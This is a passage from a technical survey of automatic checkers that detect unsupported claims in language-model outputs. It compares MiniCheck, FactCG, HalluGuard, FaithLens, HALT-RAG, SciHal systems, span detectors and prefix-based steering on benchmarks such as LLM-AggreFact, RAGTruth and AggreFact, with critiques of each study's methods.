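| Summaries of interviews and council meetings by language models | TofuEval-MediaS, TofuEval-MeetB |
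| Answers by language models and AI search engines | ClaimVerify, LFQA, ExpertQA, FactCheck-GPT |
| Steps in a language model's reasoning | REVEAL |
| Sentences that people wrote for Wikipedia | WiCE |

The developers left out datasets in which a language model had inserted errors on purpose, because they wanted errors that occur naturally. The test set had about 13,000 claims. The overall score is the unweighted average of the balanced accuracies on the ten datasets, so the 358 claims in WiCE count as much as the 3,702 in ExpertQA.

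The *MiniCheck* comparison used a fixed threshold for each checker, usually 0.5, instead of tuning one for each dataset. The results included:

| Checker | Parameters | Balanced accuracy | Cost of checking the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Undisclosed | 75.3% | $107 |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 770 million | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Undisclosed | 74.1% | $165 |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 70.4% | $0.20 |
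| GPT-3.5 | Undisclosed | 69.6% | $4.75 |
| T5 trained on NLI data | 11 billion | 61.0% | $7.39 |

MiniCheck's Flan-T5 model was trained on 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 from ANLI. It nearly matched GPT-4 at less than 1/400 of the cost. Tuning its thresholds on labelled data added only 0.4 points, so it would have worked nearly as well on a new task without such data.

The averages are similar, but results differ widely between datasets. MiniCheck did better than GPT-4 on answers from AI search engines (74.6% against 67.6%) and worse on Wikipedia sentences (72.2% against 80.4%). No checker scored above 60% on ExpertQA.

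These results are out of date. The benchmark has since added RAGTruth as an eleventh dataset, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that the best averages were about 79.5% in November 2026.

### Harder claims and larger checkers

*FactCG* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) argued that MiniCheck's synthetic claims were still simpler than what language models write. Lei and colleagues had GPT-4o turn each source into a graph, with people, places and things as nodes and the relations between them as links. A claim's number of *hops* is the number of connected links it draws on. Among supported claims, 71% of MiniCheck's document-to-claim examples had one hop, compared with 43% to 51% of the real outputs in RAGTruth. Only 1% of the MiniCheck examples had four or more hops, compared with 5% to 8% in RAGTruth. Lei and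 colleagues didn't measure MiniCheck's claim-to-document examples, whose claims are longer.

FactCG's data comes from two sources. One is a pair of question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several places. A language model turns each question and answer into a statement, which gave 14,646 examples. The other source is ordinary documents:

1. GPT-4o extracts a graph from the document.
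2. A program picks a chain of three or four links.
3. GPT-4o writes a claim that mentions everything in the chain. The document should support this claim.
4. GPT-4o rewrites the document without one of the links, which should make the claim unsupported.

This gave another 2,068 examples. The way each example is constructed determines its label, so no language model has to judge whether a document supports a claim. But the labels are correct only if GPT-4o succeeds in removing the link, and a long document may state the same fact elsewhere.

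Lei and colleagues added this data to MiniCheck's and trained the same three kinds of model. With thresholds tuned for each dataset, the average score on LLM-AggreFact rose from 74.1% to 77.2% for DeBERTa, from 75.5% to 76.7% for Flan-T5 and from 74.4% to 75.4% for RoBERTa. The DeBERTa model beat GPT-4o, which scored 75.9%, although the tuning gave DeBERTa some advantage.

They then tested whether the checkers combine evidence. They took supported claims from WiCE that depend on several sentences and deleted one of those sentences from the source. A checker passes if it accepts the claim with the full source and rejects it with the shortened one. FactCG's DeBERTa model passed for 34% of claims, and MiniCheck's for 27%. With RoBERTa, both checkers passed for 24%. FactCG's RoBERTa model changed its verdict on a larger share of the claims it had accepted (54% against 34%), but only because it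 had accepted fewer claims (about 45% against 71%). Only the DeBERTa and Flan-T5 results therefore suggest that FactCG uses the evidence better than MiniCheck, and even those models still accepted more than half of the claims they had accepted with the full source.

Another way to improve on MiniCheck was to keep the method and use a larger model. Bespoke Labs' *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B* starts from InternLM2.5, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Its training set, like MiniCheck's, has 21,000 ANLI examples and 14,000 synthetic ones, but Llama-3.1-405B wrote the synthetic examples. The model accepts up to 32,000 tokens at once, so most documents don't need splitting. In the scores collected in *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025), it averages 77.4% on the eleven datasets, compared with 74.4% for Llama-3.1-405B.

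Bespoke Labs credits much of its model's performance to its proprietary data selection. It's hard to know how much selection contributed, because the base model is also about ten times larger than MiniCheck's Flan-T5 and a different teacher model generated the examples.

The 7-billion-parameter model, MiniCheck-7B, still performs worse on complicated claims. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared it with OpenAI's o1, prompted with nine worked examples, by macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims). On claims from the LLM-AggreFact datasets, it scored close to o1 (82.0 against 85.4). The gap was wider on HoVer, whose claims combine several Wikipedia articles (74.9 against 85.3), and on CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other structured data (59.3 against 75.1).

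Seo and colleagues generated 25,200 examples from linked Wikipedia articles. Llama-3.1-405B extracts a fact from one article, generates a question about it and answers the question from another article. For example, the fact that computers execute programs leads to the question "What is a program?" After several rounds, the model combines the facts into one statement. Removing some of the articles or changing a detail makes the statement unsupported.

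ClearCheck is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on these examples and 57,000 from ANLI. Compared with training on ANLI alone, adding these examples raised macro F1 from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench and from 75.6 to 81.0 on HoVer, but only from 80.8 to 81.1 on the LLM-AggreFact claims.

The small gain on LLM-AggreFact may reflect the benchmark more than the data. According to *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026), about half the claims in AggreFact-CNN require combining several pieces of information. But step-by-step verification is rare throughout the benchmark. Even in RAGTruth, where it is most common, only about 0.9% of claims need it. A checker could therefore become much better at long chains of reasoning without its average score changing much.

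Other generators vary what makes a claim hard to check. *SynClaimEval* (2025) creates claims about long documents, and checking them requires linking either people and things or the parts of an argument. It also produces contradictions and unverifiable additions separately, so developers can control the proportion of each.

### Checkers that reason before answering

Most of the checkers described so far return only a score or a label. Many recent ones write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and some also explain the verdict to the user. Their training data must include reasoning as well as labels, and a larger model usually writes that reasoning too.

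HalluGuard, from Bergeron and colleagues, is a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. To create its training data, Llama-3.3-70B rewrote 86,024 web pages in various styles and wrote one claim for each. Half the claims were supported by the page, a quarter contradicted it and a quarter added information it didn't contain. Two Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, then judged every claim and gave their reasoning. HalluGuard was trained to prefer the larger model's answers to the smaller model's.

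Before training, Bergeron and colleagues kept only the cases where the large model's verdict matched the intended label and two other language models both preferred its answer, which left 75,360 pairs. Training raised the Qwen3 model's average on LLM-AggreFact from 73.8% to 75.7%. Most of the gain came from a few datasets, such as WiCE (68.9% to 80.1%). On RAGTruth, which is closest to the product's intended use, the score hardly changed (83.7% to 84.0%), and on AggreFact-CNN it fell by almost four points.

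Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in two stages. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for claims from existing training data. An example had to pass three filters:

- The verdict had to match the existing label.
- The explanation had to make the Llama model more confident of the right label.
- The example, when shown to the model as a demonstration, had to help it with at least half of a varied set of other claims.

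The second stage used reinforcement learning. The model generated several answers for each claim, and training favored those with higher rewards. An answer earned one point for a correct verdict, one for the right format, and one if its explanation led an untrained Llama model to the correct verdict. The last reward is a clever way to grade explanations without human readers, but an explanation could probably earn it just by stating the answer convincingly.

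FaithLens did better on average than OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 across the eleven LLM-AggreFact tasks and HoVer. *InFi-Check* (2026) also trains a checker to justify its verdicts, using 15,660 synthetic examples that include evidence sentences, error types and explanations.

It's less clear that reasoning makes the verdicts more accurate. The strongest evidence that it does comes from *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026), which trained a version of Gemma 3 with only 1 billion parameters on reasoning by GPT-4o-mini. The model scored 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 57.5% when it was trained to give only the verdict. Prompting the original model to reason lowered its score from 55.7% to 51.4%.

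The training claims came from LLM-AggreFact's development split, so they have human labels and belong to the same datasets as the test claims. The 78.1% score is therefore not comparable with the 77.4% of MiniCheck-7B, whose developers avoided the benchmark's data.

The 57.5% is also suspiciously low. MiniCheck's RoBERTa model, about a third the size, gets 72.7% on the original ten datasets without writing any reasoning. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the verdict-only Gemma model had a balanced accuracy of 21.7%, far below chance. This suggests a fault in training or in reading the model's answers, not just the lack of reasoning.

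Another problem with the comparison on SciFact is that two papers report very different scores for MiniCheck-7B. Rao and colleagues report 50.0% for MiniCheck-7B and 64.7% for their own reasoning model. Seo and colleagues measured a macro F1 of 89.8 for MiniCheck-7B on a cleaned sample of 89 SciFact claims. The differences in sample and measure are probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

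Seo and colleagues trained ClearCheck to answer either directly or after reasoning, and found no difference in its scores between the two. This is better evidence about the effect of reasoning than a comparison between different models, because the same model answered both ways. They kept the reasoning option because it lets people spot mistakes.

Rao and colleagues found that ThinknCheck was most accurate with medium-length reasoning. With short reasoning, it tended to accept claims that merely shared words with the source, and with very long reasoning, it rejected too many supported claims. Harder claims probably lead to longer reasoning, so the length may not cause the errors. Rao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with rewards for format and accuracy, but the score fell from 78.1% to 74.2% and the model relied more on word overlap.

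### Inheriting the teacher's errors

A classifier trained on a language model's labels may also learn the model's mistakes. Random mistakes do limited harm because they follow no pattern. But if the model always misjudges a certain kind of claim, nothing in its labels distinguishes the mistake from the rule the classifier is supposed to learn.

Some of the labels are wrong. Gekhman and colleagues had experts check 100 of FLAN-PaLM's labels, half of them "consistent" and half "inconsistent", and 89 were right. In ten of the 11 mistakes, FLAN-PaLM had labeled an unsupported summary "consistent". A classifier trained on these labels could learn the same bias towards "consistent" without any effect on its AUC, which measures only how well it ranks summaries.

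For *MiniCheck*, three of the developers checked 40 examples from each method and found 80% of the claim-to-document labels and 78% of the document-to-claim labels correct. Annotators agreed with the final human verdict only 85% and 88% of the time, so some examples are debatable. In one, the claim says that a woman married a man in a Scottish village, while the document says only that they lived there after the wedding.

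Student models seem to learn well despite a good deal of this noise. Randomly flipping some of TrueTeacher's labels lowered the average AUC of the 11-billion-parameter student by only 0.009, and the AUC of a much smaller T5 student by 0.028. Having FLAN-PaLM check its own labels made them more accurate but didn't improve the student. Neither result rules out harm from consistent errors, since the flips were random and a model that checks its own labels may repeat its mistakes.

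A teacher's accuracy doesn't set an upper limit for the student, as these scores show:

| Student | Teacher | Student's score | Teacher's score | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueTeacher | FLAN-PaLM 540B | 0.878 | 0.849 | AUC, summaries in *TRUE* |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | GPT-4 | 74.7% | 75.3% | Balanced accuracy, ten datasets |
| FactCG (DeBERTa) | GPT-4o | 77.2% | 75.9% | Balanced accuracy, eleven datasets |
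| MiniCheck-7B | Llama-3.1-405B | 77.4% | 74.4% | Balanced accuracy, eleven datasets |
| HalluGuard | Qwen3-32B | 75.7% | 77.6% | Balanced accuracy, eleven datasets |
| ClearCheck | Llama-3.1-405B | 83.8 | 86.5 | Macro F1, teacher given examples |

A student can outperform its teacher partly because the teacher often has an easier task when it creates the data. In MiniCheck's claim-to-document method, GPT-4 compares a fact with a few short sentences, while the student has to find the evidence in a whole document. Lei and colleagues say that FactCG can surpass GPT-4o because no language model assigns its labels. But only the labels in the data they added meet that description, since FactCG also trains on MiniCheck's examples, whose labels GPT-4 helped decide. TrueTeacher's student beat its teacher even though the teacher assigned all the new labels.

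A higher average also doesn't show that the student has avoided its teacher's particular mistakes. The student could do better on most claims and still fail on the same kinds of claim as its teacher. Checking this would require comparing the two models' errors claim by claim.

Discarding examples where the teacher disagrees with an existing label removes many wrong labels, but it also removes correctly labeled examples that the student could have learned from. Rao and colleagues dropped about 21% of their examples this way. Some of those labels may have been human errors, but GPT-4o-mini misjudged the rest. Si and colleagues added their test for variety because such a filter can leave too many easy examples. In HalluGuard, Llama-3.3-70B both writes the claims and serves as one of the two final judges, so it may miss its own mistakes.

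## Fitting an inference model to one task

A checker that does well on average can still fail on one kind of text, often because the people who label that text don't apply strict entailment. For example, they accept a chatbot's remark that it loves American pancakes, although the source only compares American pancakes with Scotch ones. A developer can either change the scoring formula, which takes almost no effort, or retrain the model on outputs that people have labelled, which takes much more.

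### Three small changes for dialogue

Steen and colleagues started with a DeBERTa model of 350 million parameters, already trained on five NLI datasets including MultiNLI, ANLI and WANLI. Its average AUC on nine of the datasets in *TRUE* was 79.8. (They multiply AUC by 100.) They then made three changes and measured each one alone:

| Change | Extra cost | Average gain | Largest gain on one dataset |
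|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the contradiction probability from the entailment probability | None | +1.9 | +9.1 (dialogue) |
| Average 15 passes with dropout | 15 passes instead of one | +0.8 | +2.1 (BBC summaries) |
| Add conversational phrases to the training data | About three hours of training on two GPUs | +1.6 | +4.2 (dialogue) |

The change to the score is a single subtraction:

$$\text{score} = P(E) - P(C)$$

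Here are invented probabilities for two replies to the pancake passage:

| Reply | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I love American pancakes, they are like Scotch ones. | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| American pancakes are nothing like Scotch ones. | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.94 | −0.90 |

Ranking by entailment alone puts the false reply slightly above the one that annotators accept. Subtraction corrects the order and leaves a wide gap between the two.

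Using the contradiction probability as well as the entailment probability works because a low entailment probability doesn't distinguish a contradiction from a fact missing from the source, a harmless remark or a paraphrase that the model failed to recognize. A high contradiction probability is more specific, since the model has to match the output to something in the source that conflicts with it. When Steen and colleagues plotted the scores, about 2,700 faithful outputs had entailment probabilities near zero, and the model had classified almost all of them as neutral. Nearly all the outputs it classified as contradictions were unfaithful.

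Subtraction can't distinguish a harmless remark from an invented date, because both are neutral. That may be why it didn't help on the BBC summaries from Maynez and colleagues, where most errors are added information. AUC fell by 0.8 on those summaries, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, and developers normally disable it once training ends. Steen and colleagues left it on, ran every input 15 times with different parts switched off, and averaged the results. This works like an ensemble without requiring several trained models, and it makes the scores steadier on machine-written text, which differs from most of the model's training data. With the other two changes in place, the 15 passes add only half a point, so many users would probably skip them.

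The third change deals with the pancake problem. Steen and colleagues wrote a list of ten phrases, such as "Here is what I know:", "I am not sure, but" and "I love that!". They put a random one in front of the hypothesis in every ANLI training example and kept the label. If a premise entails "The bridge will close", the new example is labelled as if the premise also entails "I love that! The bridge will close". Training on these 162,865 examples together with the originals teaches the model to ignore such phrases.

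The exact phrases don't matter much. In ten repeats with five phrases picked at random from the list, the average AUC was 82.7 and the worst was 82.3. A model with the other two changes but no added phrases scored 82.1.

With all three changes and the full list, the model reached 83.2. An 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on ANLI, more than 30 times larger, had scored 81.5. Averaging the results by task shows where the advantage comes from:

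| Task | Original DeBERTa | With all three changes | T5 (11 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization (five datasets) | 77.7 | 79.5 | 82.7 |
| Dialogue (three datasets) | 80.7 | 87.1 | 77.7 |
| Paraphrase (PAWS) | 87.8 | 90.0 | 86.4 |
| All nine datasets | 79.8 | 83.2 | 81.5 |

The small model scores higher overall because it does better on dialogue, but T5 is still three points better on summaries. The changes didn't make the small model worse at the other tasks. It even improved on summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, perhaps because training with the added phrases made it less sensitive to irrelevant text in general.

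The score on one dialogue dataset, BEGIN, fell slightly, from 80.4 to 79.3. In BEGIN, unlike the other two, replies containing "I" are more often unfaithful. Steen and colleagues attribute this to one of the two chatbots that wrote the replies, which apparently used "I" more and made more errors. The original model was biased toward judging replies with "I" unfaithful, which happened to help on BEGIN, so correcting the bias lowered the score.

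### Contradiction scores for single claims

HallDetect, the 2026 system in which Oukelmoun and colleagues check each fact c against up to 31 pieces k of the source, uses the same subtraction:

$$\text{score}(c) = \max_k P(E \mid k, c) - \max_k P(C \mid k, c)$$

The two maxima can come from different pieces. In one illustration, the source is a news story about a city's transit plan, which the mayor supports. The summary's claim that the mayor opposed the plan scores 0.18 − 0.86 = −0.68. A claim that the new stations will have underground parking, which the story never mentions, scores 0.06 − 0.21 = −0.15. Both scores are below zero, so either would be enough to flag the summary, but a reviewer can see that the first claim is probably a contradiction and the second an addition.

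Taking the highest contradiction score from so many pieces is risky. Without the context to identify which bridge is meant, a model could score "Traffic will use the Station Road bridge in the meantime" as contradicting "The bridge will close for six weeks", and one such mistake flags the whole output. Steen and colleagues showed that contradiction scores are reliable when a model gets the entire source in one pass, but the highest of 31 scores from separate pieces may be much less reliable.

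HallDetect ran on four datasets with the same threshold, so its results show how well one setting transfers. The ranges cover three language models that Oukelmoun and colleagues used to split the outputs:

| Dataset | F1 for hallucinated outputs | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.73–0.77 | 58–64% |
| Falsesum's artificial errors | 0.68–0.73 | 53–62% |
| Answers to biomedical questions | 0.46–0.67 | 31–51% |
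| Dialogue summaries | 0.33–0.36 | 21–22% |

On dialogue summaries, almost four in five flags were false alarms. On the biomedical answers, a simple measure of similarity between the source and output had an F1 of 0.60, higher than HallDetect's with one of its three splitters. The experiments also don't include a version without the subtraction, so they can't show how much it contributed.

### A small classifier on top of fixed models

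Goswami and Kurra use labelled examples but leave the NLI models unchanged. Their system, which they describe in Goswami and Kurra (2025), in *HALT-RAG*, works like this:

1. Cut the source and output into windows of 320 tokens, and have a RoBERTa and a DeBERTa model score the pairs.
2. Take the maximum and the mean of each kind of score.
3. Add simple measurements, such as the lengths of the texts and how many words they share.
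4. Train a small linear classifier on these numbers to predict whether the output is hallucinated.
5. Adjust its scores so that they work as probabilities. If the scores are well *calibrated*, about 80% of outputs with a score of 0.8 are hallucinated.

F1 on HaluEval was 0.98 for question answering, 0.78 for summarization and 0.74 for dialogue. In a test on summaries, removing the entailment scores lowered F1 by 4.5 points, and removing the contradiction scores lowered it by 2.1. Goswami and Kurra suggest that HaluEval may contain more unsupported additions than contradictions, which would make entailment the more useful signal.

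Calibration lets the system skip doubtful cases. When it skipped roughly the least certain tenth of the summaries, the share of its flags that were correct rose from 71% to 80%. For dialogue, that share rose from 71% to 78%, although F1 fell slightly because the system missed more errors.

Goswami and Kurra tested only on HaluEval, so there is no evidence that these results transfer to other data. They also fitted a separate classifier, calibration and threshold for each of HaluEval's three tasks. The average gap between predicted probabilities and actual rates was about one percentage point or less, but they seem to have measured it on the same predictions they used to fit the calibration, which could easily be less accurate on text from a new source. The near-perfect result on question answering also needs caution, because the classifier receives the length of each answer as an input and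 could be using a difference in length between HaluEval's right and wrong answers.

### Fine-tuning on scientific answers

The next option, which takes more work, is to *fine-tune* the NLI model, which means continuing its training on labelled outputs from the task. SciHal, a 2025 competition, compared this with approaches that take less work. To build its dataset, Li, Palfi and colleagues (*Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content*, 2025) took 488 questions that researchers had asked Scopus AI, a research assistant from the publisher Elsevier, and extracted 4,592 claims from its answers. A language model then inserted errors into 65% of the claims. Experts labelled each claim as entailed, contradicted or unverifiable from the abstracts it cited, which took about seven minutes per claim.

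Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov (2025), in *From RAG to Reality*, fine-tuned the same version of DeBERTa that Steen and colleagues had started from. They also trained a classifier on NLI probabilities and text similarity, much as in HALT-RAG, and prompted a language model with a few examples. The competition's winners reported similar comparisons in Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*. The measure is weighted F1, which averages the F1 of the three labels according to how common each one is. These are scores on the 500 claims of the public leaderboard:

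| Method | Team | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Three fine-tuned encoders, majority vote | Schopf and colleagues | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | Galimzianova and colleagues | 0.58 |
| Classifier on NLI and similarity scores | Galimzianova and colleagues | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | Schopf and colleagues | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted with examples | Galimzianova and colleagues | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | Schopf and colleagues | 0.43 |

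The full leaderboard suggests that a small fine-tuned encoder can match a well-prompted language model on this task and easily beat a badly prompted one. Both teams draw the stronger conclusion that fine-tuning beats prompting, but Li and colleagues report that another team scored 0.59 on the same claims with carefully written prompts. On the final test, the winners scored 0.62, the fine-tuned DeBERTa 0.59 and the prompting team 0.58.

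The scores are low partly because the test claims were hard to label. They came only from cases where the first expert had disagreed with a language model's label. On such cases, two experts agreed 55% of the time. Treating one expert's labels as predictions of the other's gives a weighted F1 of about 0.54, so the best systems matched the final labels about as well as the experts matched each other.

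The DeBERTa model that Galimzianova and colleagues trained scored 0.75 on 360 claims held out from the training data, which included easier ones. Merging its three labels into two gives an acceptance rate of 79% and a catch rate of 80%. The model was worst at recognizing unverifiable claims and accepted 29 of 89 as entailed. One claim it wrongly accepted cited studies of antibiotics in water as evidence that all water sources are probably contaminated, but the cited abstracts covered only engineered systems. The feature classifier and the prompted model also accepted that claim.

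Schopf and colleagues found that the choice of training claims matters even within this one dataset. They fine-tuned DeBERTa on different parts of it:

| Training claims | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| 2,092 on which the expert and the language model agreed | 0.50 |
| 1,500 on which they disagreed, like the test claims | 0.57 |
| Both | 0.56 |

The smaller set gave the better result, and adding the easier claims to it didn't help.

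Schopf and colleagues also examined why prompting did worse. When a claim included information missing from the abstracts, experts sometimes labelled it "contradiction" and sometimes "unverifiable", even with nearly identical justifications. They also tended to accept a claim with an unsupported detail if its overall meaning was right. A prompted model followed the written definitions, so it disagreed with these labels. Asking DeepSeek-R1 to split the claims before judging them lowered its score from 0.49 to 0.44, because it then rejected claims over details that the experts had tolerated.

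A fine-tuned model can learn such habits from the training labels. This raises its score without necessarily making it better at detecting support, and one group of experts' habits are unlikely to match another's. Neither team tested its models on other data. Even the SciHal result may be slightly inflated, because every question in the test set also appears in the training set, though with different claims.

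### Labels for individual words

In the RAGTruth dataset, annotators marked the exact words that the source doesn't support, whereas a label for a whole claim doesn't show a model which part is wrong. The dataset covers summarizing news, answering questions from retrieved passages, and writing descriptions of businesses from structured data. The outputs come from six language models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2.

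These labels can be used to train a *span detector*. An encoder processes the source and the output together and gives each output token a probability of being unsupported. Neighbouring tokens above a threshold form a span, which an interface can highlight. LettuceDetect, for example, is a span detector trained on RAGTruth. It uses ModernBERT, a newer encoder that accepts 8,192 tokens instead of BERT's 512, so it can usually process all the retrieved passages at once.

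Suppose an output says "The Mill Street bridge, which opened in 1931, will close for six weeks", and annotators marked the four words "which opened in 1931". A detector that flags only "in 1931" has a precision of 2/2 and a recall of 2/4, for an F1 of 0.67. Word-level scores therefore depend on where annotators start and end a span and on whether the detector found the error.

The best evidence on transfer is still Huang and Lane's test, in which a model trained on RAGTruth's labels lost more than half its word-level F1 when applied to *FaithBench*.

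RAGTruth also went into the training of HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model. Its developer is Vectara, a company that sells retrieval-based AI systems and uses HHEM for a public leaderboard. HHEM returns one score for a source and an output. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, disclose that the training data for the open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, includes RAGTruth's training set, but keep the other details confidential. They compared it with other checkers on whole summaries. These are some of the balanced accuracies:

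| Checker | News summaries by older systems | RAGTruth summaries | Meeting summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0-Open | 78.9% | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% |

The newer version of HHEM, which was trained partly on RAGTruth, improved by 11 points on that dataset and by 13 on meeting summaries, so its gains aren't limited to RAGTruth. The rest of its training data is secret, so we can't tell how much RAGTruth contributed to the improvement. MiniCheck-7B, a far larger model that wasn't trained on RAGTruth, still scored 15 points higher than HHEM on that dataset.

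### Judging unfinished text

All these checkers work only on finished sentences. *PrefixNLI* changes the task so that a checker can judge a text while a language model is still writing it. A *prefix*, the words written so far, counts as supported if the source supports some sensible way of finishing it. With the bridge story as the source, "The council will close the Mill Street" is supported, because it could continue "bridge for six weeks". "The council will close the Station Road" is not, because the story supports no sensible way of finishing it.

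Word-level labels provide the training and test examples. If annotators marked the first error in a summary, every prefix that ends before the error is supported, and every prefix that contains the whole error is unsupported. The developers leave out prefixes that end partway through the error, because the labels don't show which word makes the error unavoidable.

They started with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters and trained it on TrueTeacher's summaries and ANLI, which produced an ordinary checker called MiniTrue. They then trained its last layer on prefixes to produce MiniTruePrefixes. The table gives F1 for unsupported prefixes from RAGTruth and from SummEdits, a collection in which language models made small changes to correct summaries:

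| Checker | SummEdits prefixes | RAGTruth prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| MiniTrue | 69.8 | 27.5 |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 72.9 | 33.3 |
| MiniTruePrefixes | 78.1 | 47.6 |

Scores on RAGTruth are lower partly because only 8% of its prefixes are unsupported, compared with half of those from SummEdits. MiniTruePrefixes had its largest advantage over MiniTrue in the first third of a sentence, where its F1 was 27.0 compared with 4.9. It also did better on complete sentences, so learning to judge fragments didn't weaken its original skill. When the developers examined 60 of its mistakes, only five arose because the prefix was too short to judge. Most were the usual errors of NLI models, such as missed inferences.

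The purpose of all this is to steer the language model away from errors. At each step, MiniTruePrefixes estimates the probability $p$ that the text would still be supported after each likely next token. If $p$ is below 0.5, the method adds a penalty to that token's logit:

$$\lambda \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 1 and $p$ is 0.1, the penalty is log(1/9), which makes the token nine times less likely relative to unpenalized tokens. In one example, a summarizer was about to call a former goalkeeper "Jeremy", a name that wasn't in the article, and the penalty led it to write the correct "Nicky".

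The developers measured faithfulness as the share of summary sentences that MiniCheck-7B accepted. These are the results on the BBC articles in XSum:

| Summarizer | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 66.7% | 74.8% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 76.2% | 82.4% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 81.5% | 87.0% |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 68.3% | 76.1% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 85.2% | 87.5% |

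The 3-billion-parameter Llama with steering did slightly better than the 8-billion-parameter one without it, and used half the memory. Steering made generation take up to 2.9 times as long for the smallest Llama but only 1.4 times as long for the largest. An earlier method, which finishes the whole summary before checking each candidate token, took more than 20 times as long as steering.

The gains carry over to OLMo, a different family of language models, and to CNN/DailyMail articles, where the Llama models improved by 3 to 8 points. Ratings by GPT-4.1 also rose. But no people judged the steered summaries, so the evidence that they are more faithful comes only from automatic judges, which may make some of the same mistakes as MiniTruePrefixes. The developers tested only English news summaries, and steering requires access to the summarizer's logits, which many commercial models don't provide.

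## Performance on the errors of newer language models

Researchers may train and test checkers on the same human-labelled outputs for years, while developers replace the models that wrote them. A checker that finds the errors of a 2019 summarizer may miss those of later ones. Older checkers often lose accuracy on newer text, but how much they lose depends heavily on the kind of text and how researchers selected it. Few human-labelled tests cover models released after 2024.

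### Three generations of news summarizers

Tang and colleagues combined nine sets of human labels for summaries of CNN/DailyMail and XSum articles into a benchmark called AggreFact, and sorted the summaries into three groups by the age of the system that wrote them. The oldest summaries come mainly from systems that predate the Transformer, the middle group from early Transformers such as GPT-2, and the newest from BART, PEGASUS and T5, the leading summarizers in about 2020. None of the groups includes summaries written by a modern chatbot.

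These are some of the balanced accuracies. QAFactEval and QuestEval are not entailment models. They generate questions and compare the answers.

| Checker | CNN/DailyMail: oldest | Middle | Newest | XSum: oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, zero-shot | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 51.4 | 56.1 |
| SummaC, convolutional | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
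| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT, asked for a yes or no | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 69.2 | 62.6 |
| Number of test summaries | 2,166 | 375 | 559 | 430 | 423 | 558 |

On CNN/DailyMail, checkers scored about ten points lower on the newest summaries than on the oldest. Tang and colleagues think this is because the oldest systems made obvious errors, such as repeating themselves. ChatGPT's result fits that explanation, because it lost eight points without having been trained specifically on old summarizers' mistakes. Zero-shot SummaC, whose NLI model wasn't trained on summaries, lost 13, so outdated training data can't be the whole cause.

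The drops for individual checkers are less certain. Tang and colleagues fitted a separate threshold for each dataset and each generation, which left few validation summaries for each of the newest groups. When they used one threshold for all the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries, QAFactEval scored 67.8% instead of 61.6%, and convolutional SummaC scored 61.0% instead of 70.3%. The margins of error were about four points either way. QAFactEval clearly did worse on the newest summaries, but its drop could be 12 points rather than 19.

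Accuracy does not decline in this way on XSum. One reason is that several checkers were already inaccurate on the oldest systems, where zero-shot SummaC scored close to chance. The errors also changed less, with about 70% being extrinsic in every generation, probably because even a better summarizer learns to invent things from XSum's partly unsupported reference summaries.

XSum summaries also reword their articles more, which lowers a checker's scores even for faithful summaries. The best thresholds were lower on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail for every checker and every generation. The same kind of error was also harder to catch on XSum. When a summary's only error was an added noun phrase, such as a name that the article doesn't mention, zero-shot SummaC caught 82% of these errors on CNN/DailyMail and 49% on XSum. Most of these summaries came from the older systems, so the difference has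 little to do with newer generators.

Earlier benchmarks pooled all the summaries, which made the decline on CNN/DailyMail easy to miss. The oldest systems wrote 70% of the CNN/DailyMail test summaries in AggreFact. If each generation of systems is weighted by its number of summaries, QAFactEval averages 75.6%, almost 11 points above QuestEval's 64.8%. On the newest summaries, however, QuestEval is two points ahead. A developer who used the pooled scores to choose a checker would have been selecting mostly for the ability to find errors that current systems no longer made.

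### Summaries on which detectors disagreed

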